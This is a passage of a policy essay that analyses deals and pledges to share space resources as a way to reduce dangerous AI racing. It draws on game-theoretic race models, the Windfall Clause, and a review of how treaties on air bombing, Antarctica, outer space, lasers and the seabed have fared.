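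Forethought also describes deals that depend on uncertainty about how much there will be to share. Suppose Annie and Bob will each own either 100 units or 10, with equal probability, depending on whether space turns out to be valuable. Annie has linear utility and Bob logarithmic. Bob agrees to pay Annie 30 units if they are rich, and she agrees to pay him 8 if they are not. The deal raises the value of Bob's prospects from the equivalent of 31.6 guaranteed units to 35.5, and Annie's from 55 to 66. Once they know how valuable space is, one of them will no longer want the deal. Such deals may be hard to make before anyone owns the resources, because courts often won't enforce a promise to hand over income that may never exist.

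Great powers may not trust a deal until AI systems can monitor and enforce it, and by then one side may be too far ahead to want a deal.

### Who has no seat at the table

A deal becomes more attractive as more countries of equal strength compete. If five countries each have a 20% chance of winning, the gamble is worth only about 6 units to each, while an equal share is worth 2,000. But if two of the five would together have more than about an 89% chance of winning, they would prefer to exclude the other three and split everything between themselves. In this model, outsiders get a share only if they have a real chance of winning or of stopping the others.

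A country with neither has nothing to trade, so nothing in the bargain makes the great powers leave it a share, though they would give up little by doing so. If the United States and China left 10% of everything to the rest of the world, each would keep 4,500 units instead of 5,000 and lose less than 3% of the utility it gained from the deal.

Plans for AI agreements suggest how other countries might fare. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) contains a draft treaty whose governing council starts with only the United States and China. The draft limits further membership to states with significant power or leverage over AI, because an agreement with fewer parties can adapt faster. Scott Alexander's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) describes a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, in which the same two countries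 jointly regulate AI. Other countries become observers with almost no vote and in return get access to AI systems and a share of the wealth. Alexander calls their inclusion "a nice gesture" that isn't strictly necessary.

Weaker states have some leverage in space. The Outer Space Treaty requires that exploration and use benefit all countries, and a mining company would rather have other governments recognise its claim to ore than dispute it. The profit-sharing that Ligor and Matthews propose is essentially payment for that recognition. How much recognition is worth depends on whether the miner needs customers, ground stations or goodwill abroad. It would be worth a lot to a mining start-up in 2035 but very little to a country that already controlled most of the world's industry.

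A deal between governments may also fail the people they govern. *Freeing Thucydides* warns that if AI systems are loyal to political leaders rather than to their countries, the leaders of the major powers could take everything from everyone else and make the arrangement permanent. An even split would let an autocracy rule whoever lived in its half of the solar system for as long as the deal held. Moorhouse still prefers two powers to one, because people could compare the two systems and perhaps leave one for the other, whereas a single winner might be an autocracy anyway. That is a good reason to prefer sharing to conquest, though the deal would have to allow people to leave.

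Equal shares for individuals might not stay equal either. In the 1990s Russia gave its citizens vouchers for shares in state companies, but most people sold them cheaply and a small group of insiders became extremely rich. *Contra AI 2040 on Permanent Inequality* proposes banning people from selling their allocation of space resources. It also suggests allocating only resources within 1,000 light years at first and leaving more distant ones for later rounds, which could include people not yet born. Harsanyi's chooser would have to consider the chance of being one of those people, but governments bargaining today don't have to.

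### How much of the veil is left

Countries no longer have an equal chance of leading. American companies dominate both rocket launches and the plans for orbital data centres, and the United States also leads in AI, so its success in one field can pay for the other.

*International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) notes that a country's incentive to sign such an agreement may be sensitive to the gap between the leading country and the next. For example, according to Alexander, Plan A's creators think China would agree to it partly because China is losing the race and would benefit from an enforced tie. Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, objects that the terms that would attract China, such as access to American algorithms and time to catch up, are the ones Washington is most likely to reject. Beijing would see a deal that preserved a decisive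 American lead as containment.

Moorhouse's model allows a rough test of that objection. Suppose the United States has an 80% chance of winning. With logarithmic utility it would accept as little as 16% of the total, so an even split should be easy to agree on. With square-root utility it would want at least 64%, and with linear utility 80%. If Friedman is right about Washington, American officials either dislike risk much less than Moorhouse assumes or don't think of the contest as a gamble they could lose. Either way, the United States would reject an even split well before its chance of winning reached 92%.

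Equal splits do have some support. LawAI, a legal research institute, published a proposal for a joint US–China AI lab in which the two countries would split the computing power for running models roughly equally. It argues that having 10,000 times less computing power than a rival would be little better than having none. But official talks have been much more modest. American and Chinese officials planned to discuss AI in September 2026, and the Center for American Progress' *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) suggested that they define urgent safety concerns and share AI research.

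It is still uncertain who will dominate space industry, despite the American lead. Most of the world's factories are outside the United States, and an industry that copies itself will depend on manufacturing at least as much as on rockets. If the first seed factory is 10 or 20 years away, today's leaders could fall behind before it is built. American companies also don't know which of them will lead. Forethought similarly argues that almost everyone in the United States might now support rules against a tiny group seizing control of the government, but that the people who might benefit from a takeover will resist such rules once they know who they are. A limit on how much of the solar system any one company may control could win broad support now for the same reason, though SpaceX already has grounds to oppose it.

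Uncertainty about whom an agreement would favour has fallen most for debris, one of the two examples Ligor and Matthews chose. In 2022 they could plausibly write that nobody knew who would produce most of it. Now that the FCC has authorised SpaceX to launch a million satellites, the United States can predict that a charge on future debris would fall mainly on an American company. Asteroid mining is still a better candidate for an early agreement, because no company has mined an asteroid and no government yet has an industry to protect.

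## Pledges to share space resources as a way to slow an AI race

A sharing pledge is a promise by a possible winner of the AI race to give others part of what it gains. A guaranteed share of space would insure a country against losing the race, and it might also lead the country to race more carefully. A developer that expects to lose everything by coming second has a strong reason to skip safety tests that would slow it down. If the winner had to hand over a large part of an enormous gain, coming second would be less frightening, and everyone could take more care.

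A government or company could make a one-sided pledge, which binds it whatever its rivals do, or a conditional pledge, which binds it only once every serious rival has signed. Governments could also agree on shares in a treaty, with some way of checking compliance. A one-sided pledge needs no negotiation, but it leaves whoever makes it with nothing if a rival wins.

### From a principle to a payment schedule

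The philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed the loosest version, which doesn't specify what anyone would receive, in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. The reading-group guide *Superintelligence 28* summarises this "common good principle" as the view that people should develop superintelligence only for the benefit of all humanity and in line with widely shared ethical ideals. Bostrom wanted cooperation to start early, but too few people then took the subject seriously for a joint project, so a general principle seemed a more realistic first step.

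Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2020) later explained in *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI* why even a small share would matter. They imagine a state so rich that 0.1% of its output could give everyone in the world an excellent life. Whether that state gives 0.1% or 10% might matter little compared with whether it gives anything. They also argue that, in fairness, a girl in a village in Azerbaijan who has never heard of AI should share in its benefits because she shares the risk.

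Eric Drexler, an engineer known for early work on nanotechnology, argues that sharing requires little sacrifice when the gains are vast. *Paretotopian Goal Alignment* (Drexler, 2018) uses "Paretotopia" for futures in which all parties see very large gains. Suppose two countries each hold half a unit of resources. If the total grows by 50% and one country takes 90% of it, the other ends up 70% poorer than it started. If the total grows a thousandfold, the country left with only 10% is still 200 times as rich as it started.

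This doesn't by itself remove the temptation to take more. With logarithmic utility, increasing one's share from 50% to 90% is worth the same however large the total is. Drexler concedes this in a 2024 essay, also called *Paretotopian Goal Alignment*, and replies that most people would care much less about doubling a life-changing windfall than about doubling what they have now.

The argument doesn't need that claim about psychology if a grab might fail. Suppose a country can accept an even split or try for 90%, and a failed attempt leaves it where it started. If the total grows by half, the attempt is worth making as long as its chance of failure is below 59%. If the total grows a thousandfold, even an 8% chance of failure makes the even split better, because the country has far more to lose.

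*The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Flynn and colleagues, 2019) sets out the most detailed pledge, in which AI firms commit to donate part of any extremely large profits. It develops an idea from Bostrom's book. The rates work like income tax brackets. A firm owes nothing on profits up to 0.1% of world output, 1% on profits between 0.1% and 1%, 20% between 1% and 10%, and 50% above that. A firm with profits of $5 trillion in a world economy of $268 trillion would owe $488 billion a year, about a tenth of its profits. A firm whose profits equalled world output would keep slightly more than half of them.

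O'Keefe and colleagues wanted mainly to protect people from job losses and inequality, though they thought sharing the money internationally could also reduce hostile competition. Their clause depends on profit, so it would need changes to cover space. A company whose robots build solar collectors for its own use might take over much of the asteroid belt while reporting little profit, because it sells nothing. *England & Wales & Windfalls*, an analysis of the clause under English law, warns that a firm on Earth might avoid triggering it by paying dividends to shareholders. A pledge that specified a share of sunlight, material or territory would be harder to avoid.

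Recent work on sharing mostly concerns AI itself. Clare, Manning and Dennis, in *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing*, consider sharing computing power and expertise, access to finished AI systems, or money. One motive they list is to reduce racing by making losing seem less damaging. But they warn that sharing the means to build AI could spread dangerous capabilities and even intensify competition. A claim on future asteroids avoids this problem because it gives a rival nothing it can use to build AI today. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) treats sharing as an incentive for countries behind the frontier to join a safety treaty, so they would receive the benefits only if they accepted its rules.

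### How a pledge changes the incentive to cut corners

The standard model of an AI race comes from *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013). Each of n teams has a capability drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works safely with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

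A team values its own safe victory at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's safe victory at 1 − e, where e is the teams' "enmity" towards each other. At e = 0 a team doesn't mind who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose none of the n teams knows any team's capability, including its own. If a team cuts its safety level s by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and winning instead of losing is worth se to it, where e is the enmity between teams. But it has a 1/n chance of winning anyway, and in that case the cut adds ε to the risk of disaster. The expected gain and loss balance when se/μ = 1/n, so each team chooses s = μ/(en), up to a maximum of 1. With two teams, an enmity of 1 and μ = 0.8, each chooses a safety level of 0.4, so the race has a 60% chance of ending in disaster.

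A sharing pledge lowers enmity because the loser gets something. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) models a pledge by the winner to donate a fraction τ of the prize to good causes. If firms consider the donation d times as bad as a disaster (d < 1), enmity falls from e to e(1 − τ)/(1 − τd). In the paper's main example, with two firms, both are better off pledging the entire prize as long as d is no more than about 0.4, because neither has a reason to cut corners when there is nothing left to win.

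The calculation is simpler if the winner gives part of space directly to its rival. Enmity is then 1 minus the ratio of the value of the loser's share to the value of what the winner keeps. The table uses the earlier bargaining example, in which the winner gains 10,000 units and a loser without a deal is left with 1. It also assumes that a disaster is as bad as being left with 1 unit.

| Share both teams promise the loser | Enmity, linear utility | Safety level | Enmity, logarithmic utility | Safety level |
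|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.00 | 40% | 1.00 | 40% |
| 1% | 0.99 | 40% | 0.50 | 80% |
| 10% | 0.89 | 45% | 0.24 | 100% |
| One-third | 0.50 | 80% | 0.08 | 100% |

If utility is logarithmic, promising to share 1% of space resources cuts the risk of disaster from 60% to 20% and triples each team's expected payoff. If utility is linear, the same promise does almost nothing, and the teams have to promise a third to reduce the risk as much. The case for a small pledge therefore depends on how quickly additional resources become less valuable to governments.

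A one-sided pledge helps too, if the rival believes it. Suppose only one team promises to share 1% and utility is logarithmic. In the model, the rival then chooses a safety level of about 63%, because it has less to fear from losing. The team that made the promise chooses 54%, because it can take more care once its rival has slowed down. The overall chance of avoiding disaster rises from 40% to 57%. The team that made the promise also wins about 60% of the time, so it is better off than with no pledge, even though it gets nothing if it loses.

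A pledge by every team would do better than that. Bova and colleagues propose a clause under which the pledge takes effect only if all competitors sign, so no team risks being the only one bound. Each firm then only has to decide whether it prefers everyone joining to no one joining. They find that firms gain most from joining when the race is most dangerous, and would usually still want the pledge after learning who was ahead. The exception is a leader so far ahead that it would take every precaution anyway, because the pledge would cost it something without making it any safer.

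### What else makes the race dangerous

Adding teams usually makes the race less safe. With no pledge, the safety level in the example falls from 40% with two teams to 16% with five. Armstrong and colleagues also find that the race is safer when winning depends more on capability than on risk-taking, since a team then gains little by skipping precautions.

Surprisingly, they find that the risk of disaster without a pledge rises from 60% to 73% if the two teams know each other's capabilities, because a leader with a rival close behind cuts back sharply on safety. The 1% pledge still helps, but it lowers the risk only to 49%, compared with 20% when neither team knows who is ahead. This is a problem for a mutual treaty, because inspectors who check compliance may also reveal how close the race is.

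The policy researcher Miles Brundage, whose comments appear in *Superintelligence 28*, doubted that the model fits real AI development. Customers may prefer safe products, and some safety work may make AI more useful. If so, a team wouldn't have to choose between safety and speed, and there would be less need for a pledge.

A newer model, in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan 2026), is meant to measure how much of AI labs' hurry comes from the prize. Three labs take 18 months to get from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that outperforms top human experts in every field. In the main scenario, they have a 75% chance of causing a catastrophe during that period. A common rule on research, chosen for the labs' joint benefit, would extend the period to 69 months and cut the risk to 6%.

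In Gan's model, the prize for commercial leadership makes up half of what the labs stand to gain. If they agreed to split half of that prize equally, each would have half as much reason to race for it. This has the same effect as making the contest half as decisive, for which Gan calculates a period of 29 months and a 49% risk. Splitting the whole prize equally would take speed out of the contest, which gives a period of 55 months and a 12% risk. Some excess risk would remain because each lab still takes into account only a third of the danger it creates.

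These figures aren't evidence that labs race for the prize, because Gan assumed the racing speed and then set the strength of the contest to match it. The prize here is leadership of the AI market, so a pledge to share asteroids would slow these labs only if asteroids were a large part of what they hoped to win.

### Goals that rivals cannot divide

Energy is easy to divide, but a government may be racing for status, security or control over which values shape the future. Drexler argues that everyone could keep their relative status while becoming much richer. For example, billionaires could build starships while the poorest people had only orbital spacecraft. But he admits that the desire for power over others remains a problem. Armstrong and colleagues also leave out the case where a team would prefer a disaster to its rival's victory, which would put enmity above 1.

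Security is probably the most serious difficulty. A country that fears conquest won't slow down in exchange for a tenth of the solar system if the winner can take it back later. Drexler argues that good enough defences could protect a weaker party even when resources were very unequal, but says the subject needs more work. Attackers may have the advantage within the solar system, so a share there might reassure a country only if it came with its own defences or an outside guarantee. A separate problem is whether the winner would keep its word at all.

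A badly designed pledge could intensify the race by giving the winner more power to promote their own values. *A Windfall Clause for CEO could worsen AI race dynamics*, a 2023 post, argues that the Windfall Clause might in practice let the winning company's chief executive decide how to spend trillions of dollars on good causes. A founder might personally own 10% of the profits but direct half of them through the clause. Rival executives with different politics would then have more reason to win. The post suggests that firms commit in advance to the same beneficiaries.

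The winner of an AI race could give rivals territory in space to govern themselves, rather than a donation that the winner controlled. That should satisfy a government that mainly wants to preserve its own way of life. But it would do little for a movement that wants every galaxy to follow its values, since the movement couldn't reform any territory it gave away.

Antitrust law is a further obstacle for companies. According to the 2023 post, sharing a windfall among investors in all the AI firms would probably violate it, and *England & Wales & Windfalls* advises signatories not to publicize the clause heavily, for similar reasons. A conditional pledge works only if rivals know who has signed, so governments may be better placed than companies to make one.

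### Whether to talk about the prize

In 2018 Drexler complained that the technologies were realistic but leaders did not find them credible. A minister would probably dismiss a proposal to divide up the Sun's output. Drexler therefore proposed talking about cheap solar power and asteroid mining, and preparing draft agreements to use once AI progress made larger gains believable.

Leaders who don't believe that winning the AI race would bring them space resources will readily pledge to share them, but the pledge won't change how they race, because they aren't racing for those resources. Once they do believe it, the pledge could make them more careful, but they will also have a reason to refuse to sign or to look for a way out.

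Persuading them could also do harm. Bova and colleagues acknowledge concerns that describing AI development as a race may encourage one, and this could happen in the model. Suppose both teams think that coming second would leave them 60% as well off as winning. Enmity is then 0.4, and with μ = 0.8 both choose full safety. An advocate now convinces them that the winner will take the whole solar system and leave the loser nothing. Enmity rises to 1 and safety falls to 40%. If both then promise the loser 1%, safety recovers only to 80%, even with logarithmic utility, which is still lower than before the advocate persuaded them.

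That risk is smaller if the racers already expect a winner to take everything, as much public talk about superintelligence suggests. Musk's plans for lunar factories have also made space industry hard to keep secret. Even so, a pledge could cover space without drawing attention to it by promising to share a fixed part of all gains from superintelligence.

### When a promise is too cheap

A government could promise its rivals 99% of all galaxies and keep the solar system for itself. No probe could reach even the nearest large galaxy for millions of years, so an insincere government would make this promise as readily as a sincere one. Rivals would therefore learn very little about the government's intentions from the promise, and it wouldn't protect them from domination closer to Earth.

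Leaders might take distant resources more seriously if they expected to live long enough to use them, which Bostrom and colleagues think advanced technology could make possible. Leaders who pledged to share those resources would then be giving up more, so the pledge would be better evidence of their intentions, but they might also be less willing to share.

The Windfall Clause has a similar problem on a smaller scale. O'Keefe and colleagues calculate that a firm with a 1% chance of owing $488 billion a year from 2060 onwards gives up about $650 million in today's terms, only about 60% more than the largest corporate donor gave in 2015. They present this low cost as a reason to sign. It does make the promise easier to obtain, but it also makes signing weaker evidence of a firm's commitment to sharing.

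They suggest that firms should owe small amounts before they reach windfall profits, to show that they intend to pay and to test whether the arrangement works. For space resources, a company could start by sharing 1% of its revenue from orbital data centres or lunar mining. This would be far less generous than promising to share galaxies, but rivals could check within a year whether the company had paid.

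### What governments and companies have promised

By December 2026, neither the American or Chinese government nor any leading AI company had made a well-known pledge to give the losers of the AI race a share of space, though a less prominent pledge may exist. Fewer than twenty countries belong to the Moon Agreement, which provides for "equitable sharing" of the benefits from lunar resources, and none of them leads in AI.

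The nearest corporate precedent is OpenAI's 2019 cap on its first investors' returns, which limited them to 100 times their investment, with anything above that going to its non-profit parent. OpenAI dropped the caps in 2025, when it gave the non-profit an ordinary shareholding instead. According to the 2023 post, no firm was known to have signed a Windfall Clause and set up a legally binding trust to carry it out.

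Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. It commits them to safety controls and audits, but not to sharing space resources. It has no penalties and doesn't limit how fast they develop AI. Gan finds that it wouldn't slow the race, because each lab would still gain as much as before by going faster.

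## How treaties written before their technology have fared

Governments have several times agreed on rules for an activity before anyone could do it well, and advocates of early space rules want them to do so again. A ban can last for decades simply because nobody wants to break it, so the fairest test of a rule is whether countries that could have gained by breaking it still complied. It therefore matters how far off the capability was when governments signed and what they did when it arrived.

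| Agreement | What it banned or allotted | How close the capability was | What happened | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balloon declaration (1899) | Bombing from the air, for five years | 12 years before the first bombing from an aeroplane | Lapsed in 1905; most great powers stayed out of the renewal | Air power began to look useful |
| Antarctic Treaty (1959) and mining ban (1991) | New territorial claims and military bases; later, mining | Bases were possible; mining was decades away | Held so far | Claimants gave up little, and mining has never looked profitable |
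| Outer Space Treaty, weapons (1967) | Nuclear and other weapons of mass destruction in orbit | Already feasible | No confirmed breach | Missiles on Earth worked better |
| Outer Space Treaty, territory (1967) | National claims to the Moon and other bodies | Landings two years away, industry decades away | No state has claimed land there | Nobody has yet needed the land |
| Seabed Arms Control Treaty (1971) | Nuclear weapons fixed to the seabed | Probably feasible | No confirmed breach | Submarines worked better |
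| ENMOD (1977) | Large-scale changes to the environment as a weapon | Mostly out of reach | No confirmed breach | The technology never came |
| Moon Agreement (1979) | Lunar resources, as a common heritage | Many decades away | No major space power joined | Likely miners saw only costs |
| Law of the Sea seabed rules (1982, revised 1994) | Deep-sea minerals, through an international licensing body | Companies expected mining within a decade or two | Most countries joined; the US now licenses on its own | The US stayed out, and demand for the metals rose |
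| Blinding laser protocol (1995) | Lasers designed to blind people permanently | Prototypes existed | Held so far | Armies had other weapons and feared for their own soldiers |

### A ban that ended as flying improved

In 1899 a peace conference in The Hague banned dropping explosives from balloons "or by other new methods of a similar nature". Armies had used balloons only on a small scale, and crews could barely steer them. According to the Lieber Institute's *Modern Attack Balloons and the 1907 Hague Balloons Declaration*, the American delegate William Crozier recognised that the technology would probably improve and proposed limiting the ban to five years. Later writers disagree about whether the Americans had first fought for a permanent ban or led the opposition to one.

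The ban had other weaknesses besides its short term. Under the text in the ICRC's *Declaration (IV,1), to Prohibit, for the Term of Five Years, the Launching*, it applied only to wars between member countries and stopped applying as soon as an outsider joined either side. Any member could also leave with a year's notice.

The ban expired in September 1905, less than two years after the Wright brothers' first flight. A second conference renewed it in 1907, but by then progress in flying had made the great powers more wary, according to a historical note in lagen.nu's *Hague Declaration (XIV) on Explosives from Balloons, 1907*. France, Germany, Italy, Japan and Russia did not join the renewal, though France had ratified the first ban. Austria-Hungary had also ratified the first, but it signed the second without ever ratifying it. By summer 1914, 17 countries had accepted the renewal, according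 to the depositary's list of members, Overheid.nl's *Declaration prohibiting the discharge of projectiles and explosives from balloons*. Britain was the only European great power among them.

On 1 November 1911, an Italian lieutenant carried out the first bombing from an aeroplane, during a war with the Ottoman Empire in Libya, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *The World's First Warplane*. He broke no ban, because Italy had not signed the renewal and the Ottomans had not ratified it. The renewal was to last until a third peace conference, which never met, so it is still formally in force.

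A permanent ban in 1899 would probably have failed too, because any government that wanted bombers could have withdrawn with a year's notice. Supporters of a permanent ban won a narrower restriction in 1907 by adding the words "by whatever means" to an existing rule against bombarding undefended towns, so that it covered attacks from the air. The change did little to protect cities in the First World War, partly because a city with troops or guns in it arguably counted as defended.

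### Weapons that few governments wanted

The Outer Space Treaty's ban on nuclear weapons in orbit has a much better record, though governments gave up less by accepting it. They could already have broken it in 1967, since the United States had exploded a nuclear weapon in space five years earlier and both superpowers could launch heavy satellites. But UNIDIR's *The long shadow of the nuclear age on space security governance* (2025) explains that putting warheads in orbit would have made crises more dangerous without giving either side much military advantage. A missile in a silo is easier to maintain and control, and a warhead in low orbit passes near its target only a few times a day.

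The Soviet Union still tested the limits of the rule. From 1969 to 1983 it deployed a missile designed to enter orbit and come down before completing a full circuit, and the US government accepted that this was not a breach. The ban does not cover conventional weapons. In the mid-1970s the Soviets fired a cannon from their Salyut-3 space station, which Barentine and Venkatesan describe as the only space-to-space weapon known to have reached orbit. The nuclear ban may soon face a harder test, because American officials said in 2024 that Russia was developing a nuclear anti-satellite weapon for use in orbit, though Russia denied it.

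The Seabed Arms Control Treaty of 1971 bans nuclear weapons fixed to the ocean floor more than 12 nautical miles from the coast, but it does not restrict submarines. Both superpowers already had submarines that carried nuclear missiles and could move to avoid attack, so neither had much use for a launcher fixed in one place.

ENMOD, the 1977 convention on environmental modification, bans hostile changes to the environment with "widespread, long-lasting or severe effects". Between 1967 and 1972 American aircraft had seeded clouds over Vietnam and Laos to muddy supply routes, and diplomats worried about artificial earthquakes and hurricanes. The negotiators understood "widespread" to mean several hundred square kilometres and "long-lasting" to mean about a season, so much ordinary cloud seeding would fall below those thresholds. The treaty has mostly prohibited things that no army could do,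 such as steering a hurricane.

A moratorium on interstellar probes would start in much the same position as ENMOD. Governments might sign one readily because none of them can launch such a probe. But ENMOD's clean record is very weak evidence that they would comply once they could launch one.

### Blinding lasers and autonomous weapons

The 1995 protocol on blinding lasers addressed a technology that already worked. The US military had prototypes, and a Chinese company was advertising a portable laser that could damage eyes at long range. The protocol bans weapons specifically designed to blind people permanently, along with their sale. It allows lasers that guide bombs or measure distances, even if they sometimes injure someone's eyes.

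No army appears to have fielded blinding lasers widely since then. The narrow wording helped because it let governments keep the lasers they valued most. Governments also knew that an enemy could easily build the same weapon, and they did not want hundreds of their own soldiers blinded. The ban took nine years from when Sweden and Switzerland first raised the issue in 1986, but negotiators finished before any army depended on the weapon.

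Autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without a human decision, show how much harder it is to agree on limits once armies want a technology. Countries have discussed these weapons for more than a decade under the same convention on conventional weapons that produced the laser protocol. On 21 November 2026 they agreed to draft a possible accord by 2028 but did not commit to binding rules, the Associated Press reported in ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). A proposal by seven countries to start negotiating restrictions failed. The convention works by consensus, so any one country can block a deal.

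Countries that already have the technology, including the United States and Russia, are among the most reluctant to accept binding rules, according to The New Indian Express' *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026). Activists say drones that can strike on their own have already been used in some conflicts, although no army has deployed them widely.

Starting ten years earlier on autonomous drones might have helped governments, but the protocol on blinding lasers doesn't show that it would have been enough. An autonomous drone is far more useful than a blinding laser, since it can keep fighting when an enemy jams its radio link. It is also harder to define. Inspectors could examine a laser to see what it was for, while the difference between a remote-controlled drone and an autonomous one may be a software update. Machines that build copies of themselves would also be enormously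 useful, and they would be hard to define because their purpose would depend largely on their software.

### Claims to land and minerals

The Antarctic Treaty of 1959 is the most encouraging precedent for rules on territory, and Barentine and Venkatesan describe the Outer Space Treaty as modelled on it. Seven of its twelve original members had claimed parts of the continent, and the claims of Argentina, Britain and Chile overlapped. The treaty neither recognises nor rejects these claims, but it bans new ones while it remains in force. Claimants therefore gave up nothing and could not gain by building more stations. The treaty also bans military bases and lets the main members inspect one another's stations at any time.

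The Antarctic Treaty does not mention mining. Interest in the continent's oil and minerals grew after the oil crises of the 1970s, and in 1988 the treaty's members completed a convention that would have allowed mining under supervision. Australia and France then refused to support it, and in 1991 the members agreed to ban mining. The rules became stricter after people started to take mining seriously, the reverse of what happened to the balloon ban.

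The members already had a forum in which to change their policy, and public concern about the environment was high after the *Exxon Valdez* oil spill of 1989. They also gave up very little income, because ice covers almost all of the continent and nobody had found a deposit worth the cost of mining. A major member can ask for a review of the ban from 2048. If someone finds valuable deposits that ships and machines can reach cheaply, members will have a strong financial reason to abandon the ban for the first time.

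The Outer Space Treaty's rule against claiming territory has survived one challenge. In 1976 a group of countries on the equator claimed the stretches of high orbit directly above them, where a satellite stays over one spot on the ground. These positions were already valuable for communications. Other governments rejected the claim, and the equatorial countries never enforced it. But the challengers had no rockets and the rule suited the countries that did, so it has not yet been tested against a country with the power to take what it wants.

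Sandler considers the space treaties the only rules that all spacefaring countries consistently observe. Countries may comply partly because the treaties define so little. Governments with opposite views on lunar mining, for example, can all claim to comply with a ban on "appropriation". The 1972 Liability Convention makes a country pay for a collision in space if that country was at fault, but Sandler argues that fault is essentially impossible to prove because the convention sets no standard of care. Vague terms made agreement easier in the 1960s and 1970s, but the resulting rules now do little to discourage debris.

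The Moon Agreement of 1979 calls the Moon's resources the common heritage of mankind, and its members promise to set up an international system to govern mining "as such exploitation is about to become feasible". This is an early if-then rule, one agreed in advance that takes effect only when a stated condition is met. Nobody defined "about to become feasible", and the members postponed the hardest question, how much miners would have to share.

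In the United States, campaigners for space settlement lobbied against the Moon Agreement, arguing that no company would invest without knowing whether it could keep what it mined. The Senate never voted on it. Saudi Arabia joined the agreement in 2012, signed the American-led Artemis Accords in 2022, and left the Moon Agreement in January 2024.

The Moon Agreement complicates the idea that uncertainty about who will win makes sharing easy. In 1979 nobody knew which company would mine the Moon, or whether any would, but everyone knew that it would not be one from Uruguay, which joined the agreement, and that it might well be an American one. The two superpowers faced much more uncertainty in the 1960s, when either might have reached the Moon first and each had reason to fear that the other would claim it.

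### How the seabed rules lost their hold on the United States

The deep seabed is the closest parallel to asteroid mining. It holds a great deal of metal beyond any country's territory, and only a few countries have had the means to reach it. In 1967 Malta's UN ambassador, Arvid Pardo, proposed treating it as the common heritage of mankind. Mining companies were then interested in nodules, potato-sized lumps containing nickel, copper and cobalt.

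The 1982 UN Convention on the Law of the Sea provided for an International Seabed Authority to license mining. A company that wanted a site had to find two of about equal value and hand one over to the Authority, which could mine it through its own company, the Enterprise, or keep it for developing countries. The convention also capped production to protect countries that mined the same metals on land, and miners could be forced to sell their technology to the Enterprise.

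The United States, Britain and West Germany refused to sign. By late 1993 enough countries had ratified the convention for it to take effect a year later, but nearly all of them were developing countries. In 1994 governments therefore rewrote the mining rules, before any mine had operated under them. They dropped the production caps and the forced sale of technology, and no longer required members to pay for the Enterprise's first mine. They also offered the United States a guaranteed seat on the Authority's Council and let countries take part provisionally while deciding whether to ratify.

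Germany and Britain joined after the revision. The United States took part provisionally until 1998, but the Senate never approved the convention, which required a two-thirds vote. The revision had removed most of what the United States objected to, so the original terms were only part of the reason it stayed out.

The Authority now has 171 member states plus the EU, according to *How to Govern the Deep Ocean?* (2026), a blog post from RIFS, a German sustainability institute. It has been writing mining rules since 2000 and has finished those for exploration but not those for commercial extraction. The Enterprise is still in development. By July 2026 the Authority had issued 31 exploration contracts, and more than 40 governments supported a moratorium on mining, according to *Nations Meeting in Jamaica Urged to Maintain Deep-Sea Mining Moratorium* (2026), a press release from the Center for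 Biological Diversity, a campaign group.

The United States began to act outside this system in April 2025, when President Trump ordered federal agencies to speed up seabed mining, including in international waters. The agencies use a 1980 American law that Congress passed as an interim measure until the country joined a seabed treaty.

The Metals Company, a Canadian firm, held exploration contracts with the Authority through subsidiaries sponsored by Nauru and Tonga. Shortly after Trump's order, it announced that it would instead ask the United States for permission to mine. The Authority's Council asked for an inquiry into whether its contractors had broken their obligations, and the two subsidiaries sued. EJIL: Talk!'s *Institutional Discretion, Due Process and the Common Heritage of Humankind* (2026) calls these the first contentious proceedings brought before the Law of the Sea tribunal's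 seabed chamber.

In July 2026 the chamber issued interim orders that let the inquiry go ahead, according to PINA's *Deep-sea mining talks end without a framework… again* (2026). Later that month the Council extended the Nauru subsidiary's exploration contract, though governments insisted that the extension did not mean they approved of the subsidiary's conduct. The episode shows that the Authority can threaten a company that wants to keep its contracts but has nothing comparable to take from the United States.

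Other companies have followed. In the Clarion-Clipperton Zone, the richest known nodule field, firms have sought or obtained American rights to an area about half the size of that already designated internationally for mining, according to a Mongabay analysis in The Maritime Executive, *US Deep-Sea Mining Claim Areas Rival ISA Licenses in Size*. Most of these applications date from the past year and a half. Some overlap with areas the Authority has contracted to other firms or reserved for developing countries, and some overlap with one another.

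The US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) has certified The Metals Company's exploration application, a step towards a licence. Conservation groups challenged the certification in court on 30 September (Center for Biological Diversity, *Lawsuit Challenges Trump Administration Greenlighting of International Deep-Sea Mining Exploration Permit*, 2026). The company also wants a permit to extract minerals commercially, and expects a decision on both the licence and the permit by mid-December (Marine Technology News, *The Metals Company Hopes for US Seabed Mining Permit Decision Next Month*, 2026).

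The Authority can already accept applications for commercial mining, but The Maritime Executive reports that no company has submitted one. Defenders of mining outside the Authority can argue that companies have waited a quarter of a century for rules that still don't exist. Nobody has begun commercial seabed mining anywhere, so the seabed rules are losing influence over the United States before the industry has produced anything. The expectation of future value is enough to lead a government away from such rules.

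### How little nine cases can show

The table's nine rows provide less evidence than nine independent cases would, because four of them come from three treaties that the United States and the Soviet Union largely shaped between 1966 and 1977. The two governments had similar reasons for signing all three, so the treaties' success is closer to one observation than to four.

The more serious problem is that there was never a strong temptation to break most of the rules. Only the balloon and laser rules covered a capability that clearly arrived while some armies wanted it, and one rule failed while the other held. If every success rate from 0% to 100% seemed equally likely beforehand, one success and one failure would leave a 95% range of about 9% to 91%. Counting the seabed as a second failure would lower the range to about 7% to 81%. Either way, the record is consistent with early rules usually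 working or usually failing.

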